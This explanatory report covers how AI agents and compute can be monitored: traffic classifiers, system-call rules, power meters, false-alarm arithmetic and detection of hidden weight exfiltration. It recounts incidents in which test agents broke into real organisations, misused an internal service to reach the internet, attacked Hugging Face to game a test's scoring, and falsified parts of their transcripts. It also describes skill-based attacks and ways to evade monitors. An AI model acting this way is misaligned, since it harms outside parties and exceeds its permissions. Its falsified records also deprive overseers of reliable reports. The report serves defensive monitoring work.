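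These scores apply to agents doing what they were built for, because Zhang and colleagues chose prompts that would trigger each agent's special function. An email-writing agent that receives a health question may answer in plain text like any other chatbot, and its traffic then reveals little.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) identified agents using a website that recorded each visitor's connection details and every mouse movement. In their own tests, a simple classifier distinguished six web agents from one another, from people and from older automated crawlers with 100% accuracy. A website owner could use this to enforce a ban on agents, but the classifier would give an agent the same label whether it was buying a ticket or copying the whole site.

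Even detecting that a program is an agent can be difficult without knowing what it connects to. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested ways to find unapproved agents on a Windows computer. The test included several "behavioural twins", programs that behaved like agents but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin. The paper's own detector, which also checks the identity of the remote service, flagged none of them and found every agent in most of its runs.

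In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified which language model produced network traffic. They sent 60 prompts repeatedly to ten models on their own server and recorded 60,000 exchanges. A random forest classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time, and 92.2% of the time when there were 20 models to choose from. This method might help a verifier confirm that a server runs only approved models, but the operator could disguise a model's traffic, and Pouryousef and colleagues did not test a determined attempt to do so.

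They also tried to recognise six categories of prompt, including adversarial requests. Their classifiers used only the replies and averaged 67.4% accuracy on prompts absent from the training data, against 16.7% for guessing. The classifiers caught 71% of adversarial requests, and 66% of the prompts they labelled adversarial were correctly labelled. Since the categories were equally common, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 7%.

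That result is limited evidence that harm can be detected. The experiment had only ten adversarial prompts. Models often answer such prompts with a short refusal, so the classifiers may partly have detected refusals, and refused requests are the least worrying kind. The server also sent each piece of text as a separate message, without the random filler that OpenAI and Microsoft introduced after *Whisper Leak*.

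### Several agents at work

Pouryousef and colleagues then studied teams of two to five agents working on a shared task. The tasks fell into ten categories, including bargaining, fixing bugs, analysing contracts and reviewing medical cases, and none were malicious. All the agents used the same small model, so the observer could not use differences between models to identify the category. The observer saw the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model but not the messages among the agents.

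A random forest identified the category of tasks it had not been trained on with about 85% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The most useful feature was the size of the bursts of data that agents sent to the model. A likely reason is that agents have to send the model their working material, and a contract, for example, is longer than an opening offer in a negotiation.

Some providers pad packets to hide their sizes. Pouryousef and colleagues did not test padding on the teams, but they removed every feature based on packet sizes or amounts of data, which is roughly what perfect padding would achieve. The classifier still identified 54% to 59% of the tasks correctly from timing, pauses and the order of exchanges alone. Padding therefore removes much of the signal but leaves a substantial part. To hide the rest, a provider would have to delay messages or send fake ones, which makes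 the service slower or more expensive.

Changing how the agents coordinated reduced accuracy by about as much. In some teams every agent could message every other, while in the rest a central planner relayed all messages. The classifier was 83% accurate when trained and tested on the same arrangement, but only 52% accurate when trained on one and tested on the other. It had evidently learned how the team was organised as well as what the team was doing.

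This drop matters for monitoring because nobody in the experiment was trying to evade detection. Developers often reorganise their agents, and each change might make a detector less accurate until someone retrains it. Splitting a task among several agents gives limited protection. An observer who saw only one agent's traffic could identify the team's task 66.5% of the time without a central planner and 78% with one.

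### What the agent's own computer can record

An observer with access to the agent's computer can learn much more. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) ran agents in a virtual machine and recorded their network traffic and system calls. A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. The recording includes the calls of every program the agent starts.

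AgentSpy reduces each run to three lists: the commands the agent ran, the files it read or wrote, and the servers it contacted. It converts the counts in each list to proportions and compares two runs, *a* and *b*, by

similarity = Σ min(*p*<sub>*a*</sub>, *p*<sub>*b*</sub>) ÷ Σ max(*p*<sub>*a*</sub>, *p*<sub>*b*</sub>)

where the sums cover all the items in that list. Suppose one run makes three quarters of its connections to server A and a quarter to server B, while another run divides them equally. The similarity is (0.5 + 0.25) ÷ (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6. Identical proportions give 1, and runs with nothing in common give 0. AgentSpy averages the result over the three lists.

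Bühler and colleagues ran Codex with three models on 77 tasks, three times each. They then made mixed sets by replacing one or two of the three runs with runs of a different task. In 92.2% of comparisons, a set of runs of the same task was more alike than a mixed set. AgentSpy did not have to name the task, and guessing would be right half the time, so this figure is not comparable to the accuracy that Li and colleagues report. The comparison was also easy, since the other task was always the one whose instructions differed most from the original's.

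AgentSpy uses fixed rules instead of a trained classifier to raise security alerts. It raises an alert if the agent reads passwords or private keys, changes files outside its working folder, runs programs from untrusted places, gains extra privileges, or contacts a server not on the task's permitted list. The rules use only system calls, not the recorded traffic.

Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on attacks hidden in skills, the add-on instructions and scripts that agents use for particular jobs. They chose one attack from each of five categories and ran it five times, along with five runs of the same task without the malicious instruction:

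| Attack | Does AgentSpy detect it when the agent carries it out? |
|---|---|
| Stealing data | Yes |
| Destroying data | Yes |
| Disabling the machine or a service | Yes |
| Installing malware | Yes |
| Planting a backdoor | No |

The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with malicious instructions, and AgentSpy flagged 14 of those 18. AgentSpy raised no alert in the other 32 runs. All four attacks it missed were the backdoor, which added the address of an attacker's server to the settings of Git, a tool for sharing code. The agent made this change inside its own folder, where it had permission to write, and the change would do harm only if the agent later sent code to that address.

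There were no false alerts in 32 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 9%, and ordinary agents may well break the rules more often than these did. Two of the researchers examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test, and found unrequested network access in eight. In one of these, the agent had tried an ordinary web search that the task did not call for. The rule on network access would raise an alert for that search if the search engine was not on the permitted list. Bühler and colleagues did not apply the security rules to these runs.

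### What the extra access adds

One example shows how much more system calls reveal than the agent's log or network traffic. An agent follows a skill's instruction to run a script that supposedly refreshes a store of data. The script uploads the user's private keys to an outside server and then does the job the user asked for. The agent's log shows one successful command. A network monitor would record a small encrypted upload to an unfamiliar address, but not its contents. The system calls show a program opening the private key and then connecting to that address.

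This evidence comes closer to proving harm than packet sizes do, but AgentSpy works only if someone has decided in advance what the agent may access. A script that used the same key to update the company's own website would also break the rule on private keys. The owner can permit such exceptions, just as a computer's owner can permit mining on it.

System calls also don't show why an agent took an action. Bühler and colleagues mention a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public website without permission. It did so only to get a web address it could cite. A record of system calls could show the upload, but the record would look much the same if the agent had meant to leak the data.

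This kind of monitoring uses system calls, which come from the operating system rather than the hardware and contain the names of files, programs and servers. These names can be as private as the text of a prompt. Someone who sees a file name such as "resignation letter" can infer a good deal without opening the file.

The operating system also has to be trustworthy. Bühler and colleagues assume that it is, and they control the virtual machine in which the agent runs. A company could do the same for agents on its own computers. The monitoring would probably not slow the agents much, since the study found no significant difference in running time, although its test could have detected only a large one. A government inspecting a rival's data centre would have no more reason to trust the monitoring record than to trust the GPUs' own counters.

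## The same actions in a test and against a real company

Li and colleagues' agents attacked a practice copy of an online shop. In 2026, AI agents taking similar security tests at Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organisations. The agents did much the same things as in an ordinary test, but to companies that had not agreed to it.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic tests its Claude models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into another machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three exercises that went wrong. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that supplies test environments.

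In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of a live database. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic found the break-ins by reading transcripts, the written records of a model's reasoning, commands and results. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found all three incidents, which involved six runs. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither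 had detected anything. The public registry's security system had removed the malicious package after about an hour.

Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a larger incident that came after several warnings. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. They had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service. They misused this service to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets.

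According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat.

An internal team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission around 26 May. Three alarms followed:

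| Date | What raised the alarm | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network | Traced the scan to the test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Failure of the package service after heavy use by the agents | Found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual requests concerning identities and access rights | Stopped the test and, on 20 July, connected it with the attack on Hugging Face |

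OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and four days after Hugging Face announced it. The evidence came from records of accounts and credentials. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server's name and the same outside storage account in its own investigation.

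Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. METR's assignment excluded OpenAI's own investigation, so OpenAI is the only source for the dates in the table.

The alarm on 27 June correctly detected a scan, and the responders traced it to a specific hacking test. Agents are supposed to hack in such a test, so this explanation made the alarm seem less serious. The alarm on 5 July came closest to detection by resource use, because the agents had overloaded a service. A faulty program can also overload a service, and the responders discovered the break-in only when they examined the service's accounts and settings.

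Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the intruder. It then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* gives a later count of about 17,600 actions, which the company reconstructed from the agents' logs on a rented computer.

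METR's investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. GPU measurements did not trigger the alert in any of these incidents or in ROME's mining.

### Why the GPU's activity is the same

A language model calculates each new token from its weights and the text it has received so far. Suppose an agent in a test produces a command to connect to an address that should lead to a simulated server but, because of a configuration mistake, leads to a real company. The GPU does the same calculation as it would if the address were configured correctly, because the weights and text are the same and the calculation finishes before the command reaches either machine. Recordings of the GPU's power in the two cases would differ only by the noise found between repeats of the same test.

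A classifier that receives identical measurements must give identical verdicts. With noisy measurements, it flags the same share of both kinds of case on average, so its detection rate equals its false-positive rate. If that share is *d* and the base rate of real attacks is *r*, then

precision = *rd* ÷ [*rd* + (1 − *r*)*d*] = *r*

An alarm therefore doesn't help determine whether the target was real. If all of Anthropic's 141,006 runs had produced the same measurements, a detector that flagged every run would have been right 6 times, or about once in 23,500 runs. A stricter threshold would remove the same share of false alarms as of correct ones.

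This reasoning is exact only for a single step. Over a whole run, a real server's replies and delays differ from a simulated server's, and this affects the agent's later calculations. The research model in Anthropic's third incident stopped when it identified its target as real, which also changed how long the GPU was busy. A classifier might therefore learn to distinguish real servers from simulated ones.

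A monitor needs to distinguish authorized attacks from unauthorized ones. An agent hired to test a company's live systems could receive the same replies, after the same delays, as an intruder's agent. If the owner's consent is the only difference between two attacks, their compute, power and network signatures can't tell them apart at any point in the run.

The text often doesn't show consent either. OpenAI reports that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe, even though OpenAI had set the task. It had switched off these safeguards to measure what the models could do. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company had to use a model on its own machines instead.

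An agent's written reasoning can reveal more. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, but it is plausible given how openly the agents discussed cheating.

A model's reasoning can also be mistaken. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A monitor that relied on this conclusion would also have treated the real internet as a simulation.

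### A list of permitted destinations

A network monitor can distinguish a simulated server from a real company by its address, which a GPU monitor doesn't record. The tester can list the permitted destinations and the monitor can flag traffic to any other address, as with AgentSpy's rule on network access.

Network monitoring would have worked well in Anthropic's tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, so a single connection to the internet would have shown that something was wrong, and the monitor would have had almost no legitimate outside traffic to confuse with an attack. It would also have tested the assumption that the models were offline, which Anthropic and Irregular shared but nobody had checked.

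The list still has to identify the target correctly. In the first incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real web address, so a list that used the name might have permitted the attack. The monitor also has to cover the connection that the agent's commands use, not just the connection to the model.

In OpenAI's tests, the agents' machines were allowed to contact the package service. A monitor between those machines and the service would have recorded connections to a permitted address, even while the agents were using the service to reach the internet. A second monitor, on the service's outgoing connection, would have been more likely to detect unfamiliar destinations, although such a service has to contact outside sites to do its job.

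Hugging Face is also a normal destination for AI developers, and OpenAI was one of its customers. The agents used ordinary public web services to control the machines they had taken over at Hugging Face. A rule that permits an address permits every use of it, including downloading a public dataset and stealing a private one. Telling these uses apart requires knowing which account requested which file and whether it had a right to that file. A service's access records can show this, but packet sizes and timing don't. The alarm that finally led OpenAI to discover the attack came from such records.

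OpenAI has since restricted its research computers to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk work may no longer reach the internet directly or through another service, except for limited access through a service that keeps copies of web pages. OpenAI also monitors the approved connections for intrusions, data theft and unusual volumes of traffic. This makes sense because the agents had misused an approved connection.

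These restrictions suit a test with a narrow purpose. An agent that does research or books travel for a customer has to visit sites that nobody could list in advance. A short list of allowed sites would block much of its work, and a long one would include many sites it could misuse.

Permission can also change while the target address stays the same. A security tester's contract might allow scanning a company's network but forbid copying its customer database. The contract might also expire at midnight, after which the same traffic would be an intrusion.

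In treaty verification, the operator under inspection would probably write the list, and a dishonest operator could describe an intended victim as a client. The verifier could ask the supposed client to confirm this, but asking would reveal the test to another party. A monitor cannot confirm it from network traffic alone.

### How much data leaves

A network monitor records the volume of data as well as its destination, but volume would have been a poor guide to the thefts from Hugging Face. One stolen archive was 16 megabytes, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary work, since an average episode of harmless programming in Li and colleagues' experiment produced 65 megabytes of traffic. Another stolen file was 731 megabytes, which would take 73 seconds to transfer at 10 megabytes a second. Hugging Face's business includes sending large files to strangers, so a limit low enough to catch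 the larger theft would also have flagged many legitimate downloads.

Theft of a large model's weights is much easier to notice. A model with 500 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up one terabyte. At 10 megabytes a second, copying it takes

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 10,000,000 bytes a second = 100,000 seconds

or about 28 hours. By comparison, a server that produces a billion tokens a day sends out about 4 gigabytes of text, at roughly four bytes a token. That is an average of about 46 kilobytes a second, so the theft would send data more than 200 times as fast. Encryption and packaging add to the size of short messages, but even if they made the text traffic 50 times as large, the theft would still exceed it fourfold.

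This comparison depends on where the meter is. A company that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out about 46 megabytes of text a second before packaging. A theft at 10 megabytes a second would raise that total by about a fifth, which could look like a busy day. A meter on each group of servers would make the theft much easier to spot. The company could also compare the data leaving each group with the number of tokens that group had served.

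Anthropic uses the size of its models to help protect them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards called ASL-3. Anthropic's report on these safeguards says its measures against weight theft by non-state attackers include "egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave its systems. According to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025), the limits are meant to help detect theft as well as prevent it. The company expected to eventually set them so low that even an attacker who had taken over much of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected.

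A limit of 1 megabyte a second would stretch the one-terabyte theft to 11.6 days, and a limit of 100 kilobytes a second to 116 days. During that time, staff could notice the intruder in some other way. But the limit cannot be lower than customers' legitimate traffic, and a thief who compressed the weights or sent them out by several routes would need less time.

Volume alone also doesn't show whether a transfer was authorised, because companies copy their own weights between data centres and a meter would record the same terabyte for an unauthorised copy. But authorised transfers of this kind are rare and planned, so a company can list them in advance far more easily than it can list every website an agent might need.

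### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker who controls the server that runs a model could steal the model's weights without sending a large file. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who hides the weights in the model's normal answers to users. A model usually chooses each token partly at random from several plausible ones, and whoever controls the choice can use it to encode information. The answers go to permitted destinations and need not be longer than usual, so neither a list of addresses nor a volume limit would expose the theft.

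If each token carried one hidden bit, sending a terabyte would take 8 trillion tokens. A small service handling a billion tokens a day would need about 22 years, while one handling a trillion a day would need eight days.

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the answers are what the model should have produced. If a verifier has the model, the prompt and the random numbers the server was supposed to use, it can repeat the calculation and compare the tokens. Legitimate answers don't always match exactly, because small rounding differences between GPUs can change a token. Rinberg and colleagues therefore developed two ways to estimate these legitimate differences, so that the verifier can tell when an answer differs by more than it should.

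They tested the method on models with 3 to 30 billion weights, much smaller than the one in the example above, and concluded that it can provide strong protection at little extra cost to the company running the model. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same kind of theft with tests designed for continuous monitoring, like the running total of evidence that Kimpson and colleagues used for power readings.

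The method relies on the same input leading to the same computation, as it should, which is also why a GPU monitor can't tell a test from a real attack. But it requires the prompts, the answers and the weights, so it goes well beyond monitoring hardware. It also checks only whether the model produced an answer. The commands that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face would presumably have passed, because the models did produce them.

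## How many alarms would be false

A monitor of AI activity would examine huge numbers of cases, nearly all of them harmless, so even a low false-positive rate could produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose it examines *N* cases, of which a fraction *r* are targets (the base rate). If it flags a fraction *d* of the targets and a fraction *f* of the harmless cases, it raises *rdN* correct alarms and (1 − *r*)*fN* false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore

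precision = *rd* ÷ [*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*]

When targets are rare, precision is high only if *f* is much smaller than *rd*.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this formula to computer security. It begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but also 9,999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. The base-rate fallacy is to overlook how rare the disease is and expect a chance nearer 99%.

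He then imagined a small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would be real. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, only 2% would be real, even if it caught every intrusion.

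### GPUs, data centres and agents

Take 10,000 GPUs that never train a model. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which uses the GPUs' own counters, wrongly flagged 3.06% of 30-second windows. A day has 2,880 such windows, so treating each one separately would give

10,000 × 2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 880,000 false alarms a day

or one per GPU every 16 minutes. If 1% of the windows were really training, about a quarter of the alarms would be correct.

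The power meter for a whole data centre does far better, because Kimpson and colleagues designed its test to have a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. If a verifier started the test afresh each day at 1,000 honest facilities, it could expect about

1,000 × 0.001 = 1 false alarm a day

The simulations are compatible with between 0.5 and 4.4 false alarms a day. Restarting the running total of evidence matters because it typically shrinks by a factor of about 10<sup>24</sup> during a day of honest work, and a training run that began later would first have to make up that loss. If one more facility were secretly training with the most effective disguise, nearly half of the day's alarms would be real. Inspectors could probably cope with that, although about 30% of honest operators would face at least one false alarm a year.

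For AI agents, assume that one session in 10,000 is harmful and that a monitor detects 95% of harmful sessions with a false-positive rate of 1%. Its precision is

0.0001 × 0.95 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.94%

so only about one alarm in 106 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 10,000.

Li and colleagues tested their traffic classifiers on only 189 harmless episodes, far too few to show that the false-positive rate is below one in 10,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

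Nobody knows the true base rate. OpenAI has used a monitor that reads its own coding agents' sessions. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. No real session triggered the highest level. The moderate alerts amount to at most one in 20,000 sessions, but the monitor may have missed some cases, and OpenAI's employees are not typical users. If one session in 100,000 were harmful, the precision in the example would fall below 0.1%.

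### Alarms in a working security centre

Large organisations already have staff in security operations centres (SOCs) who deal with this problem. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, though from 2020 an automatic system handled some of them. Only 0.01% of the alerts were related to a successful attack.

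That figure isn't quite the precision, because at least another 27% of the alerts came from real attacks that failed. A single attack can also set off many alerts. One break-in through a database in November 2021 caused about 1,100.

Another 49% of the alerts were benign triggers, meaning that the alert was technically correct but the activity was legitimate. An authorised scan of a company's own network, for example, could cause one. In interviews for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), security analysts attributed most of their so-called false positives to benign triggers. A more accurate sensor would not prevent these alarms, because the sensor already detects the activity correctly.

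Yang and colleagues also found that the network alerts, despite their number, could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in those years.

False alarms also affect how people treat real ones. Axelsson cited research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, and concluded that most people would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. Before the data breach at the American retailer Target, security software raised alerts, but staff did not act on them. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) still describes the number of false alarms as overwhelming.

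### Waiting for repeated alarms

A verifier could ignore isolated alarms by grouping the 30-second windows into blocks of five and reacting only when the classifier flags all five. If errors were independent, an honest block would trigger a reaction with probability 0.0306<sup>5</sup>, or about one in 37 million. The 10,000 GPUs would then cause roughly one false alarm a week instead of 880,000 a day.

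But a GPU often runs the same program for hours, so the classifier's errors on that GPU are probably not independent. In the extreme case, the classifier always mistakes one harmless program for training and never makes any other mistake. If 306 of the 10,000 GPUs run that program, the false-positive rate is still 3.06%, but every block on those GPUs passes the five-window test, so the verifier gets about 176,000 false alarms a day.

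Real errors probably lie between these extremes. Completely misjudging about 16 of Rahman and Tajdari's 537 non-training runs would produce their false-positive rate.

A harmless load with a regular cycle could cause the same kind of repeated error at a data centre's power meter for weeks. Watching it for longer would only make the false alarm more certain.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from each facility's own records, using periods when it is known not to be training. The threshold would then account for local peculiarities, such as a power controller with a regular cycle. Recording 5,000 five-minute windows, the number they simulated for comparison, would take 17 days. But at a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 days, a verifier would wait almost three years on average to see one, so it would have to estimate the daily rate from shorter windows. That again requires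 assumptions about how errors are correlated.

Someone must also check that the operator isn't training during those 17 days. Axelsson warned that an attacker could teach a detector to treat forbidden activity as normal. When the reference recordings for Kimpson's single-GPU monitor contained hidden training, the monitor failed to detect it.

### A cheap alarm and a closer look

False alarms do less damage if an alarm only starts a closer inspection. Suppose a traffic monitor screens a million agent sessions a day, 100 of them harmful. With the error rates above, it flags 95 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. A second, more resource-intensive check then examines only the flagged sessions. If this check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the monitor's, it still flags about 90 harmful sessions and 100 harmless ones.

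The inspection works like a rule that two detectors must agree. The table compares this with other rules, assuming independent errors and one harmful session in 10,000:

| What raises the alarm | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Either of two detectors | 99.75% | 1.99% | 0.5% |
| Both detectors together | 90.25% | 0.01% | 47% |

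Rahman and Tajdari argue that an evader would have to fool monitors on the chip, the cluster and the whole facility all at once. That is true if an alarm from any one monitor is enough, but then their false alarms add up. Requiring an alarm from every monitor makes false alarms rare, but an evader then has to fool only one.

The second check helps much less if it is wrong in the same cases as the first. For example, an authorised security test may look malicious in both the network traffic and the agent's log. An inspector needs a different kind of information to clear it, such as the client's written permission.

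Inspecting 10,000 sessions at ten minutes each would take more than 200 people a full working day. Software could do most of the reading, but this inspection would still expose the contents of thousands of benign sessions.

Microsoft has automated part of this work for hundreds of thousands of organisations. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, by Freitas and Gharib (2024), reports that the model that sorts genuine incidents from false and benign ones has 87% precision but only 41% recall. The model works on incidents that other detectors have already flagged, so real attacks are far more common in its data than in ordinary network traffic. They say a system acting without human approval would need very high confidence, such as 99%, because a mistake could disable important equipment. Reaching that level is often impractical, so the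 system makes recommendations to human analysts.

### Actions that finish in seconds

A four-month training run contains about 35,000 five-minute windows, so a verifier who isn't convinced by one suspicious window loses little by waiting for the next. A harmful action, however, may be over before the first window ends.

In the database break-in that Yang and colleagues describe, the attacker found an open port at 3:42 a.m. and was downloading files to the server by 3:44. Most of the 1,100 alerts came afterwards, when the captured server began scanning other computers and trying to log in to them. An alarm at that stage could still limit the damage, but it was too late to prevent the break-in. The security team noticed about two thirds of successful attacks on the day they happened, and investigations took 53 days on average.

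Collecting evidence over many sessions from the same account would help a monitor catch a persistent offender, but not someone who opens a new account for each attack or needs to steal a password only once.

To prevent harm, a monitor must judge each action before it happens. OpenAI's monitor reviews sessions afterwards, but SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster version could eventually check actions beforehand. A 1% false-positive rate would be a bigger problem for that version because it would apply to each command. If errors were independent, a harmless session of 20 commands would have an 18% chance of being wrongly interrupted at least once.

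### Stricter thresholds leave more room to hide

A verifier can always reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector gives each window a score, and that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for honest work, 3 for disguised training and 6 for undisguised training.

| Threshold | Honest work flagged | Undisguised training flagged | Disguised training flagged |
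|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 99.99% | 75% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 46% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 98.9% | 24% |

Raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.72 cuts false alarms by a factor of 100. It barely affects the detection of undisguised training, but the share of disguised training that the detector flags falls from three quarters to less than a quarter. Testing the detector only on undisguised training would miss this drop.

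A higher threshold would also let the operator do less to disguise the training. Suppose the average score is proportional to the share of time that a GPU spends training, and the operator accepts detection in half of all windows. The GPU could then train for 39% of the time (2.33 ÷ 6) at the lower threshold and 62% at the higher one. Raising the threshold would give the verifier fewer false alarms to investigate, but the hidden run would finish in less than two thirds of the time it would need at the lower threshold.

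Gathering evidence over a long run can partly make up for this, as long as disguised windows still look more suspicious than benign ones on average. If a harmful action fits into one window, the monitor's operator must accept either more false alarms or more missed attacks.

### When normal work changes

A threshold also becomes outdated when chips, models or serving software change. Suppose a software update raises every honest score in the illustrative example by 1. At a threshold of 2.33, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 9%. At 3.72, it rises from 0.01% to 0.33%, which is still low but 33 times as high. A verifier who had hired just enough inspectors for the stricter detector would then have far too few.

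If many facilities installed the same update in the same week, the 1,000 honest facilities could go from about one false alarm a day in total to hundreds within days. An operator who wanted to hide a training run could start it while inspectors were busy and could easily attribute any alarm to the update.

Changes can also cause missed detections, which are harder to notice because no alarm prompts anyone to look. For instance, an operator might install power-smoothing equipment to help the electricity grid and weaken the training signal at the meter.

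Rahman and Tajdari used only NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020. Their error rates may not apply to other chips, such as those designed by AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon, which need their own tests.

Microsoft retrains its models every week and, before using a new version, checks that it performs within a few percentage points of the previous one. It accepts small drops because newly added security products can make the scores fluctuate. This routine depends on a steady supply of incidents that customers have investigated and labelled as real or false. A treaty verifier might go for years without a confirmed case of secret training, so it would have to stage its own disguised runs to test whether an updated detector could still catch it.
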